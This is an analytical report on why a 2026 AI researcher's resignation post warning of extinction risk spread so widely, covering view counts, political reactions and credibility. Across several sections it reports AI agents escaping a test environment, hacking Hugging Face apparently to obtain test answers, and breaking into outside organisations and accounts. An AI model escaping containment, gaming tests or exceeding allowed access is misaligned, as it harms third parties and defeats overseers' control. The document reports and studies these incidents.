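# Public mobilisation for AI safety: how one social-media post spread concern, and what drives sudden shifts in attention

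## The post of September 2026 and how its reach is counted

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its most contested worry is that some future system will escape human control and kill everyone, and people who build AI have voiced that worry in public for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom the press calls the godfather of AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the danger. Jan Leike left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left its rival Anthropic in February 2026, both with public warnings. In September 2026 a researcher whom few people outside the industry had heard of gave much the same warning, and it spread further than any of the others. Lichtenberg (2026) described this contrast two days later in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

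### The resignation and the thread

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time, Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X, the social network that used to be Twitter. He was 27, a Cambridge-trained mathematician, and had spent about three years on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model picks up its basic abilities. He did most of that work at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to the GPT-4o model according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, and the last of it at Anthropic. (A few reports give another date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, has him posting on Monday, which is a slip, and the copy of the post in The Indian Express bears the date 9 September, presumably because it was already Wednesday in India.)

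Coxon opened by announcing his resignation and accusing both companies of irresponsibility. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at practically everything, and it is self-improving if it does the research that produces its own successors. He said the systems now on the way would be able to hack anything and would acquire real power and resources. Headlines picked up a sentence from his third post, which said that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private.

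The thread is testimony about what his colleagues believe and contains little argument that they are right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy. Yet Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, granted that a man with Coxon's career could speak to how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but warned that other parts of what Coxon said were speculative or outside his expertise.

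In his fourth post, Coxon explained why people build a technology they expect might kill them. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI have not really absorbed the stakes. Staff at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and conclude that they had better get there first. He called this a hubristic gamble that no private company should launch by itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, corrected cruder summaries by noting that Coxon never said the companies' safety work was fake, only that it was inadequate to the pressure on it. Coxon was milder still when he spoke to reporters on the Wednesday. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the corners a company under that pressure would have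 to cut later.

His requests were modest compared with his diagnosis. He said he was optimistic about coordination, and thought that the summer's attack by OpenAI's own software agents on the AI company Hugging Face made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace. But he wrote that heading off a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is much more tentative than demanding a ban. In the last post, he asked researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment "to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as an appeal to follow his lead, although the post contains no request that anyone resign.

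Coxon first meant only to quit, but changed his mind because he thought the resignation might do some good if it spread, according to TMZ's account of his CNN interview, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). He had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Within hours of the post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with him, and by Thursday senators of both parties had responded.

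Coxon discussed the risk with Anderson Cooper on CNN on Wednesday 9 September. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction," a qualification missing from the headlines. He said the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure, because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. He feared a later system, not yet built, that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He thought such a system might come soon, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

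### How long he had worked at Anthropic

Critics attacked Coxon over his tenure almost at once, and reports of it are confused. In his first post he wrote of three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which is easy to misread as three years at each. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes his tenure correctly in the text, but its headline places all three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic.

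Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's post, repeats that figure but also cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and notes that critics put his tenure at six weeks. These accounts cannot all be true, since someone who joined in July would have been there about two months at most by early September. The four-month figure fits Coxon's statement that he left two months before his shares vested, or became his to keep, which takes six months at Anthropic. Had he joined in July, he would have been at least four months short. Both the figure and the statement are his own, and no outlet cites an employment record. But Marcus, who is not an ally of his, also complained of false claims about his tenure and suspected that they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

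None of this casts doubt on his three years of work at two leading companies, but it does limit what he can have seen at Anthropic, the company he described in most detail.

### The reported view counts

Most posts on X show a public view count, and journalists cited the count on Coxon's post all week. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* reported 86 million views on the Wednesday morning. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported "more than 70 million" on the same day, and Axios reported 115 million. Mint and Fortune (2026) then reported larger totals, as did Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* later in the week.

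| Date of report | Reported figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, morning | 86 million views | One post | Harding |
| 9 September | More than 70 million views | One post | PBS News Hour |
| 9 September | Over 115 million views | The post announcing the resignation | Axios |
| 10 September, morning | More than 100 million "people" overnight | "His posts", so apparently the thread | Fortune, carrying the Associated Press |
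| About 10 September | More than 125 million views | One post | Mint |
| 10 September | Over 150 million views | One post | Fortune |
| About 11 September | 164.8 million views | "Coxon's warning", probably the first post | Tom's Guide |
| 13 September, morning | 169 million views | The first post | paddo |

The reported figures seem to conflict mostly because the count was rising by the hour and reporters read it at different times. A script or article can also be several hours old by the time people hear or read it, and "more than 70 million" was still true when the post had 115 million views. The count rose fastest at the start. About half of the 169 million views had come in by Wednesday morning, the first morning after Coxon posted, and fewer than 20 million were added from Thursday to Sunday. Growth was slowing by then, so a later total slightly above 170 million would be unsurprising.

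X counts each post separately, so adding up the counts for all seven posts in the thread would count a person seven times if they read to the end. The Associated Press wrote of "his posts", but its figure is so close to the other reported figures that it probably also came from the first post alone.

The first post announces the resignation and accuses the companies of gambling with people's lives. The line about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade comes two posts later, and that post has its own count. Most coverage overlooked this. Mint and PBS News Hour, for example, both quoted the extinction line with the first post's count. That count doesn't show how many users went on to read the third post. Many people probably came across the line in news reports instead, and X doesn't count them.

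### What X counts as a view

According to X's *About view counts*, anyone logged in who views a post adds to its total, wherever on the site they see it and whether or not they follow the author. Repeat views count, so a user who sees a post on a computer and later on a phone adds two views. Authors' views of their own posts also count. In its definition for software developers, X describes the measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen and warns that it is "not unique".

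The post's 169 million views include repeat viewings, so fewer than 169 million people saw it. If the average viewer saw it three times, the audience was about 56 million people, and if five times, about 34 million. These averages are illustrative, because X does not show the real one on the post. The Associated Press nevertheless reported the views as people, and Lichtenberg made the same mistake by writing of over 100 million "accounts".

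The view count overstates how many people saw the post on X, but it also leaves out everyone who heard the warning elsewhere. It excludes people who read the post embedded in a news article, got a screenshot from a friend or saw Coxon on television. Outsiders also can't tell from the public total whether anyone paid for any of the views. X shows a post's owner separate figures for paid and unpaid views, but only within 30 days of posting.

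A view also doesn't show that someone read the post or agreed with it. The post only has to appear on the screen, and the user may scroll past it half a second later. The total includes views by critics, such as a user quoted by The Indian Express who complained that Coxon had used the attention to offer "zero solutions". By 13 September, paddo recorded, the first post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. The lack of a response does not show that a viewer was unmoved. When Twitter introduced the counter in December 2022, its owner, Elon Musk, said that over 90 per cent of users read without posting, replying or liking, Firstpost reported at the time.

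View counts are more useful for comparing posts. Leike's resignation post of 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's figures. Repeat viewing presumably inflates all of these numbers, but it could explain the 28-to-1 gap between Coxon's post and Leike's only if it inflated Coxon's count far more. The attention on X that week was therefore unusual, though nobody can say how many people saw the post.

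### Attention, concern, salience and mobilisation

Attention is how much people look at, search for or talk about a subject in a given period. The view count is a crude measure of it. Another sign was that Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, as Gizmodo noted.

Concern here means how worried people tell pollsters they are. The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), published with Coxon's interview on 10 September, cites an NBC News poll in which 70 per cent of American adults were more worried than excited about AI. The poll was already out two days after the thread, so it can hardly measure the thread's effect.

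Salience is how high a subject ranks among the things people care about or vote on, so someone can worry about AI and still vote on the price of petrol. The best evidence of salience around this case concerns electricity and land. Lichtenberg reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved over the summer to pause or restrict them. Lichtenberg also cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 per cent of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. Politicians were reacting to AI as an issue that could lose them votes, but the issue was chiefly power bills rather than extinction.

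Mobilisation is people acting on a concern, for example by joining a group, donating, protesting or contacting a representative. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Nolan (Lichtenberg gives the number as more than 1,100). Coxon's closing appeal to researchers was an attempt to prompt more action of this kind.

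Of these examples, only the attention clearly followed the thread. The letter and the governors' moves came before it, and the poll very probably did too. A post can get a huge view count whether the public changes its mind in a week or was already worried and grows no more so.

### Four explanations of the surge

In a WIRED interview quoted by Gizmodo, Coxon attributed the post's spread to timing, pointing to the recent run of AI systems breaking out of their test environments. On this explanation, real incidents had made the public more willing to listen. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon before he posted, told PBS News Hour that the post spread mainly because an insider was leaving the industry and colleagues who stayed then supported him. A third explanation is that X's ranked feed, which selects and orders posts for each user by predicted reactions,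 happened to promote this post after failing to promote similar ones. A fourth is that campaigners organised the surge by arranging press coverage and early shares before Coxon posted.

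## The view that real AI incidents had prepared the public

Garrison Lovely, a journalist with a forthcoming book on the race to build superintelligence, wrote in his newsletter Obsolete that Coxon's claim was nothing new to people inside the industry. He thinks it reached everyone else because it followed a "seemingly never-ending" run of alarming AI stories that summer, which began when the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. If he is right, some other warning would probably have caused much the same alarm before long, even without the post.

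There is a good case for this view, because the incidents gave people evidence for part of a warning they had been asked to take on trust. AI has never killed everybody, and until July people could also reasonably doubt that AI systems would slip out of their makers' control, since software normally stays where its owners put it. Then OpenAI and Anthropic admitted, nine days apart, that their own systems had not stayed where they were put. Coxon could point to a real event, and he did so in the thread and again on CNN, where he said that OpenAI's agents had "hacked into third-party infrastructure entirely of their own accord", according to International Business Times.

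Warnings from before the summer, including Sharma's in February, had much less impact. Daniel Roher, an Oscar-winning film-maker, released a documentary on the risks of AI in March. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by the Hindustan Times as *America's great AI freakout has begun*, that he had expected the film to have a bigger impact. In the week of Coxon's post, friends and relatives began calling him to ask what he thought of the danger.

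Coxon's phrase "warning shots" supports this view less than it seems to. In AI safety, a warning shot is an incident small enough to survive and alarming enough to learn from. In the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints in full, he used the phrase only to explain his optimism about a slower pace. He was making a claim about the companies, not the public. His remark to WIRED about timing is the one relevant to why the post spread.

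The Journal's reporters also attribute the public's concern only partly to the incidents. They describe a backlash that had been building for months over data centres, possible job losses and Flock Safety's AI-enabled surveillance cameras, as well as the Hugging Face attack. Someone angry about the cameras could have shared Coxon's post without having heard of Hugging Face.

### What the public learned, and when

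In July, OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack, inside an environment meant to contain them. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described this as the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

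The public heard about it in instalments, with other companies' incidents in between:

- 16 July: Hugging Face announced a break-in, which it said an autonomous AI agent system had driven from start to finish, as Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, reported. OpenAI's part in it was not yet public.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, by the dating of Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). It had weakened their usual refusals to help with hacking for the purposes of the test.
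- 28 July: OpenAI added that the models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms while trying to reach Hugging Face, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, in incidents going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.
- 4 August: The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on an OpenAI model had twice taken unapproved actions involving real outside accounts and services. The task did not require either action, according to Representative Casar's office. Meta disclosed an incident in early August too.
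- 26 August: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in.

Four of these six dates concern the same attack, so the summer's incidents were largely one incident, which each new account showed to be bigger than previously reported. This series of disclosures may have held people's attention better than a single full disclosure would have. The last one came out less than two weeks before Coxon posted, so the attack was still recent news.

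Several other disclosures came too late to prepare the public. The Free Press Journal argues that timing amplified Coxon's impact because Anthropic revealed a fourth break-in by its models that same week. That revelation may have kept the story going, but it can hardly explain tens of millions of views in the first night. Disclosures involving Google and Australia's Medicare portal, and OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing the training of its latest models, came later in September and could only prolong existing attention.

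### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event to explain how disasters get a subject onto the political agenda. Such an event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm must fall mainly on a particular place or community. Officials and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time.

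The last condition matters because officials and companies that hear first can settle on an account of what happened, and perhaps fix the problem, before anyone else asks. If everyone hears at once, officials and companies lose that head start, and people who have wanted to change the law for years gain an example that the whole country knows.

Someone still has to use an incident to argue for change. Birkland compared news coverage and congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the aftermath depended heavily on which groups were already organised. Hurricanes do enormous damage, but hardly anyone had organised to press for prevention, so Congress talked mostly about relief. After earthquakes, an established group of scientists and engineers argued for research and safer building. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off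 Alaska in 1989, environmental groups were ready, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year after more than a decade of deadlock. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both organised, and they fought over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor partly melted down but nobody was killed. Opponents could call it proof of the danger, and supporters could call it proof that the safety systems worked.

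The Hugging Face attack easily meets the first conditions. It was sudden and the first of its kind, and most of the harm it pointed to lay in the future. It also affected a specific community, Hugging Face's users. The company advised them to replace their access credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the attack injured nobody and left nothing to photograph, whereas the *Exxon Valdez* spill put pictures of oil-soaked seabirds on front pages.

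The condition about timing is only half met. Congress and the public both learned of the break-in from the victim, but OpenAI gave the first account of its own role. Anthropic's incidents fit the condition even less well, because some were more than three months old when the company described them, too late to be seen as sudden events.

Three Mile Island looks like the closest precedent, a near miss in a technology that already had organised critics and defenders. That case would lead us to expect an argument over what the attack meant, and it began within a week of OpenAI's admission. By 28 July enough people were calling the attack a publicity stunt that the German technology writer Marcel Weiß published an exasperated rebuttal, *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß, 2026). Readers who took the attack for a boast about the power of OpenAI's models had no reason to be frightened by it.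 Coxon may have had them in mind when he wrote in September that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt.

Birkland's theory is about how problems reach legislatures, so it doesn't explain why one post spreads and another doesn't. But it suggests that politicians and campaigners would have reacted to the incidents well before Coxon posted.

### Whether attention rose before the post

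Politicians reacted quickly. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, a White House official said that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By then, members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill to make developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits.

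On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, House Homeland Security Democrats sent OpenAI a letter full of questions, and the campaign group Public Citizen called on Congress to open an investigation. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) described the attack as a "historic inflection point". The group was using a fresh example to press for federal oversight, and Birkland thought the work of such groups was decisive.

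On 4 August, Senator Warner's office (2026) announced that he and four other Democratic senators had written to the administration about its unpredictable oversight of advanced models. The senators said the previous month had provided "a dramatic example of these potential risks", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. On 10 August, 29 House members wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-led the OpenAI letter. Common Dreams reported that he also joined 18 other Democrats in asking the Republican Speaker to call the companies' chief executives to public hearings, arguing that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". When OpenAI answered his questions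 on 31 August, Casar's office replied that the answers were insufficient and that the company had failed to release its logs.

Politicians made statements within about a week of every round of disclosures up to early August, without prompting from Coxon. Democrats, who could not call hearings by themselves, wrote most of the letters. The audit bill was the main sign of bipartisan interest.

Some of the apparent political response to Coxon was also a response to the incidents. On 9 September, the day after he posted, two senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pointed to new evidence that the agents' campaign was broader than OpenAI had disclosed. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the company's response to the July breach and cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan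 Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Both gave the July attack as their reason for writing, so they might well have sent the same letters even if Coxon had kept his job.

The press also reacted, although the available measure is crude. PULSE, an automated tracker, scores how quickly articles on a subject appear and how many outlets publish them. PULSE's *Hugging Face breach* (2026) recorded a burst of coverage on 21 July that included the New York Times, NBC News, Axios and TechCrunch. PULSE's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) recorded a second burst on 2 September, six days before the post, made up of four articles from four outlets. Four articles is a very low threshold for calling something a trend, and a count of articles doesn't measure how many people read them.

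Incident stories also competed with a lot of other AI news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes on its public monitor of AI incidents in the news that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The note is undated, so it may not describe this summer. If it does, a reader in August could have seen more incident stories than a year earlier and still found them easier to miss.

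Nearly all the signs that ordinary people were interested in the risk of human extinction from AI date from after the post. The Hindustan Times reports that Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual page views that week. This was a record for the article, so its views in July and August must have been lower. Nate Soares co-wrote a book whose title includes the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and his publisher told him that it sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sells in a week. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House commission on AI, was at his daughter's hockey game on the Thursday when two parents asked him what was going on. Other people repeatedly asked him the same question that week.

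Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000 per cent from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. The article does not give the number of searches in August, and a 5,000 per cent increase could mean a rise from only 200 searches to 10,200. The figure is probably evidence that hardly anyone was searching for the phrase in August, which began just after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures.

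Search data can also mislead. A forum post, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, reports that Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. One commenter tentatively suggested a European Commission consultation as the cause, but noted that its dates did not quite fit. A rise in searches is much easier to trust when several other measures rise in the same week, as they did in September 2026.

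However, nearly all these measures concern extinction. Someone who read about the Hugging Face attack in July would more likely have searched for Hugging Face or OpenAI than for whether AI would kill us all. The figures therefore show that interest in extinction rose only after the post, but they don't show whether few people noticed the incidents. Settling that would require a daily count of searches and news stories about the attack itself from 16 July to 7 September.

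### Why the surge came seven weeks late

If the incidents caused the September panic, the delay needs explaining, because the panic should have come in the last week of July. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, seven weeks before Coxon posted on 8 September. In that time the public also learned of the events that followed and of Anthropic's confession, but fear did not surge on anything like the September scale. Platformer complained in late July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

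Some people may have been prepared without the incidents. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack, pollsters had already found that a majority of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry had been growing since late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The people reporters spoke to in September often mentioned AI insiders rather than the break-ins. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who had been reading posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction when she stopped short on her walk home from the school run.

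Defenders of the incident view can accept all of this and reply that an incident changes how people receive a later message. A report of a security breach at a company that most readers have never heard of, in which nobody was hurt, doesn't sound like the end of the world. Most people file it away. When an insider then says that these systems may kill everyone, they remember that the systems have already broken out once, and the claim sounds less like science fiction. One of the worship leaders at a Miami church told his minister that the news felt "next level" because it was now everywhere in the press and no longer "an isolated thing". Rakesh Shah of the cybersecurity company Quest Software said that the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic posts had together changed what his customers talked about. They used to assume that hackers wouldn't target them or wouldn't succeed, and now they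 were preparing for a breach. (His company does sell security software.)

This view is plausible, but it would fit a delay of any length. It can be tested against the other warnings of those seven weeks, since a public that the incidents had prepared by early August should have been readier for those too. Lovely published an article on 4 August about what the attack revealed about AI's risks, according to the list in TIME's *Garrison Lovely*. *AI models are escaping their cages*, a congressional op-ed from Representative Lieu's office, argued for a kill switch and pointed out that a human who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. METR's report described 700 agents joining an attack. Yet in September Lovely judged that Coxon's message had broken through as nothing else ever had, presumably including his own article. The incidents cannot have been enough by themselves,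 or one of these earlier warnings would have taken off first.

The incidents may still have been necessary. Leike and Sharma warned before them and Coxon after, and his post spread much further than theirs. But the three resignations also differed in other ways, such as Coxon's newspaper exclusive and the quick public support he received from a senior colleague. Three cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in spread was due to the summer's incidents.

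The incidents may also have affected the industry more than the public. People who build or study AI discussed the Hugging Face attack intensely. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects some of this discussion, in which Roon, a popular pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, seemed spooked and was soon debating the attack with Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. If the attack made researchers more willing to back a colleague in public, it would have helped the post spread even if most people who saw the post had forgotten the attack or never heard of it. This would also explain why the surge came only after a researcher resigned. It fits what Coxon wrote about warning shots, which concerned the companies, and would mean that insiders drove much of the surge.

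A fairly cheap survey could test the claim about the public. Researchers would remind half of a random sample about the Hugging Face attack, show everyone the same insider's warning, and see whether the reminded half found it more believable or were more inclined to share it. A large difference would support Lovely's claim. If there were no difference, the long run of incidents before the post would look more like a coincidence.

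## The view that an insider's resignation made the warning credible

Hardly anyone who saw Coxon's post could check it, because the systems he feared don't exist yet and the companies keep much of what they know about the current ones to themselves. People who can't check a claim tend to judge the speaker instead. On this view, people believed Coxon because he had spent three years building the technology, he had just quit a job that most people in his field would love to have, and a senior colleague who was staying said the same evening that he was right. The view also holds that the same words from a professor or a campaigner would have got little attention.

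Some writers expressed this view at the time. Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, credited Coxon's authority and Anthropic's quick confirmation. In his newsletter piece *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) called the endorsement from inside the company "the part that matters".

### Hubinger's confirmation

The endorsement came from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on making AI systems do what their makers intend. He replied on X, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

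VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his reply the next morning beside one from Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He was writing in a personal capacity, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), and also said that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Lichtenberg reported that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

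Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon started his thread, though the Wall Street Journal text in Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* puts it at "minutes later". The ID number of each X post encodes the time of posting. By those numbers, Coxon started his thread just after 5 p.m. in California, Hubinger answered at about 6.27 and Marks at about 11.18. Hubinger's reply was therefore early enough to help with most of the first night's spread. International Business Times cites a BBC count of more than 10 million views for what seems to be this reply, more than Jan Leike's resignation post drew in 2024.

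Hubinger confirmed less than many readers probably assumed. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030, whereas Hubinger referred to the next decade, which runs to 2036. In a follow-up, Hubinger said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about self-improving AI leading to superintelligence. He agreed with Coxon about what people at Anthropic believe, but not that the company was behaving irresponsibly. He described it as "trying its best", whereas Coxon had written of "gambling with our lives".

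### Why a colleague's word counts for more

An elite cue is political scientists' term for a statement by a leader or recognised expert on which other people base their own views. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the classic account. Most people have no time to study AI, so they adopt the view of someone who seems to understand it.

An outsider who agrees with Coxon has usually read the same articles as everybody else, so their agreement adds little information. Hubinger knows what staff at Anthropic say to each other and could have contradicted Coxon if Coxon had made it up. He also announced that the company had no plan for the central problem of his own department, although he had reasons to keep quiet because he still drew a salary there and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This makes his statement more credible, for much the same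 reason that courts give extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them.

This is about the strongest testimony possible that people at Anthropic are frightened, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton are the people Coxon was describing.

An insider's resignation is much weaker evidence that AI may actually kill everyone. People who already fear AI are more likely to take a job in AI safety, and at Anthropic they work with others who fear it too. If four people there share that opinion, they probably didn't reach it independently, so their agreement should count for less than four independent opinions.

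### What the lost shares prove

An act is a costly signal if it is harder for an insincere person than for a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, it can show employers that someone is able, as long as able people find it easier to complete. Coxon's costly signal was leaving before his Anthropic shares vested, which meant, he told Axios, that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

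Imagine 200 researchers who warn about AI, of whom 100 mean it and 100 do not. Suppose that 10 of the sincere ones would quit just before their shares vested, but only 2 of the insincere ones would. Of the 12 who quit, 10 are sincere, so someone who began at even odds should now think it about 83 per cent likely that a researcher who quits like this is sincere. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds by how many times likelier the act is from a sincere person than from an insincere one. Here that is 1 × 5, giving odds of 5 to 1.

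The answer depends heavily on the reader's initial estimate of Coxon's sincerity and on how much more likely a sincere person is to quit. If a suspicious reader starts by giving him a 10 per cent chance of being sincere, odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9. That is about 36 per cent, so the reader should still think he is probably faking. The factor of five is also invented. Quitting can bring fame, which an insincere person might want more than shares. If a sincere person is only twice as likely to quit, an initial estimate of 50 per cent rises to only 67 per cent.

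A bigger problem with using the shares to explain why the post spread is that almost nobody knew about them. Coxon's thread doesn't mention them, and Axios published its scoop shortly after 7 p.m. in New York on the Wednesday, when the post already had about two-thirds of the views it would have by Sunday. Viewers could see from the first sentence that he had resigned. Resigning is a sacrifice too, but every earlier leaver had also resigned.

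The shares were probably worth a lot. They would have vested in early November, and Anthropic went public later that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, as he told Axios in the same interview. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, it presumably raises OpenAI's too. However, the temporary ban on improving models that he had suggested would be terrible for OpenAI's shareholders. In November the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked him on stage why he hadn't given the shares up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and agreed that it was "blood money", as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* recounts. After a few days of ridicule, he pledged to donate the shares' full value to unnamed AI safety organisations. The pledge is weak evidence of his sincerity,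 because a man who cared only about his reputation would have made it too.

The 83 per cent is the probability that Coxon means what he says, not that he is right. People make enormous sacrifices for false beliefs. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October.

Experts sincerely disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Some 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI to be dangerous. This is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend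 to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The public can't learn which cluster is right from a resignation, even one that involved sacrifice. Forlini complained that Coxon had brought no "receipts", and even VandeHei and Allen, who urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

### The earlier resignations

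Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 suggests that an insider's costly departure is not enough to make a warning spread widely. He worked on governance and left that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers required leavers not to criticise the company, or they would lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported it, and he kept the shares.

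| Who left | Main message | What he gave up, besides the job | Reach on X | Support from serving colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI would not act responsibly near human-level AI | Vested shares, as he believed | No post on this scale | A joint letter, which serving OpenAI staff signed anonymously |
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Not known | 6.1 million views | No comparable public confirmation |
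| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" from several connected crises | Probably little, after about three years there | About 1 million views | No comparable public confirmation |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Unvested shares | 169 million views | Hubinger, Marks and Benton, by name |

Kokotajlo risked more than Coxon did, because he stood to lose shares he had already earned. Seniority can't be the explanation either. Coxon was a researcher who had been at the company for a few months, while Leike had been one of the heads of OpenAI's alignment work, Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, and Geoffrey Hinton was more senior than all of them.

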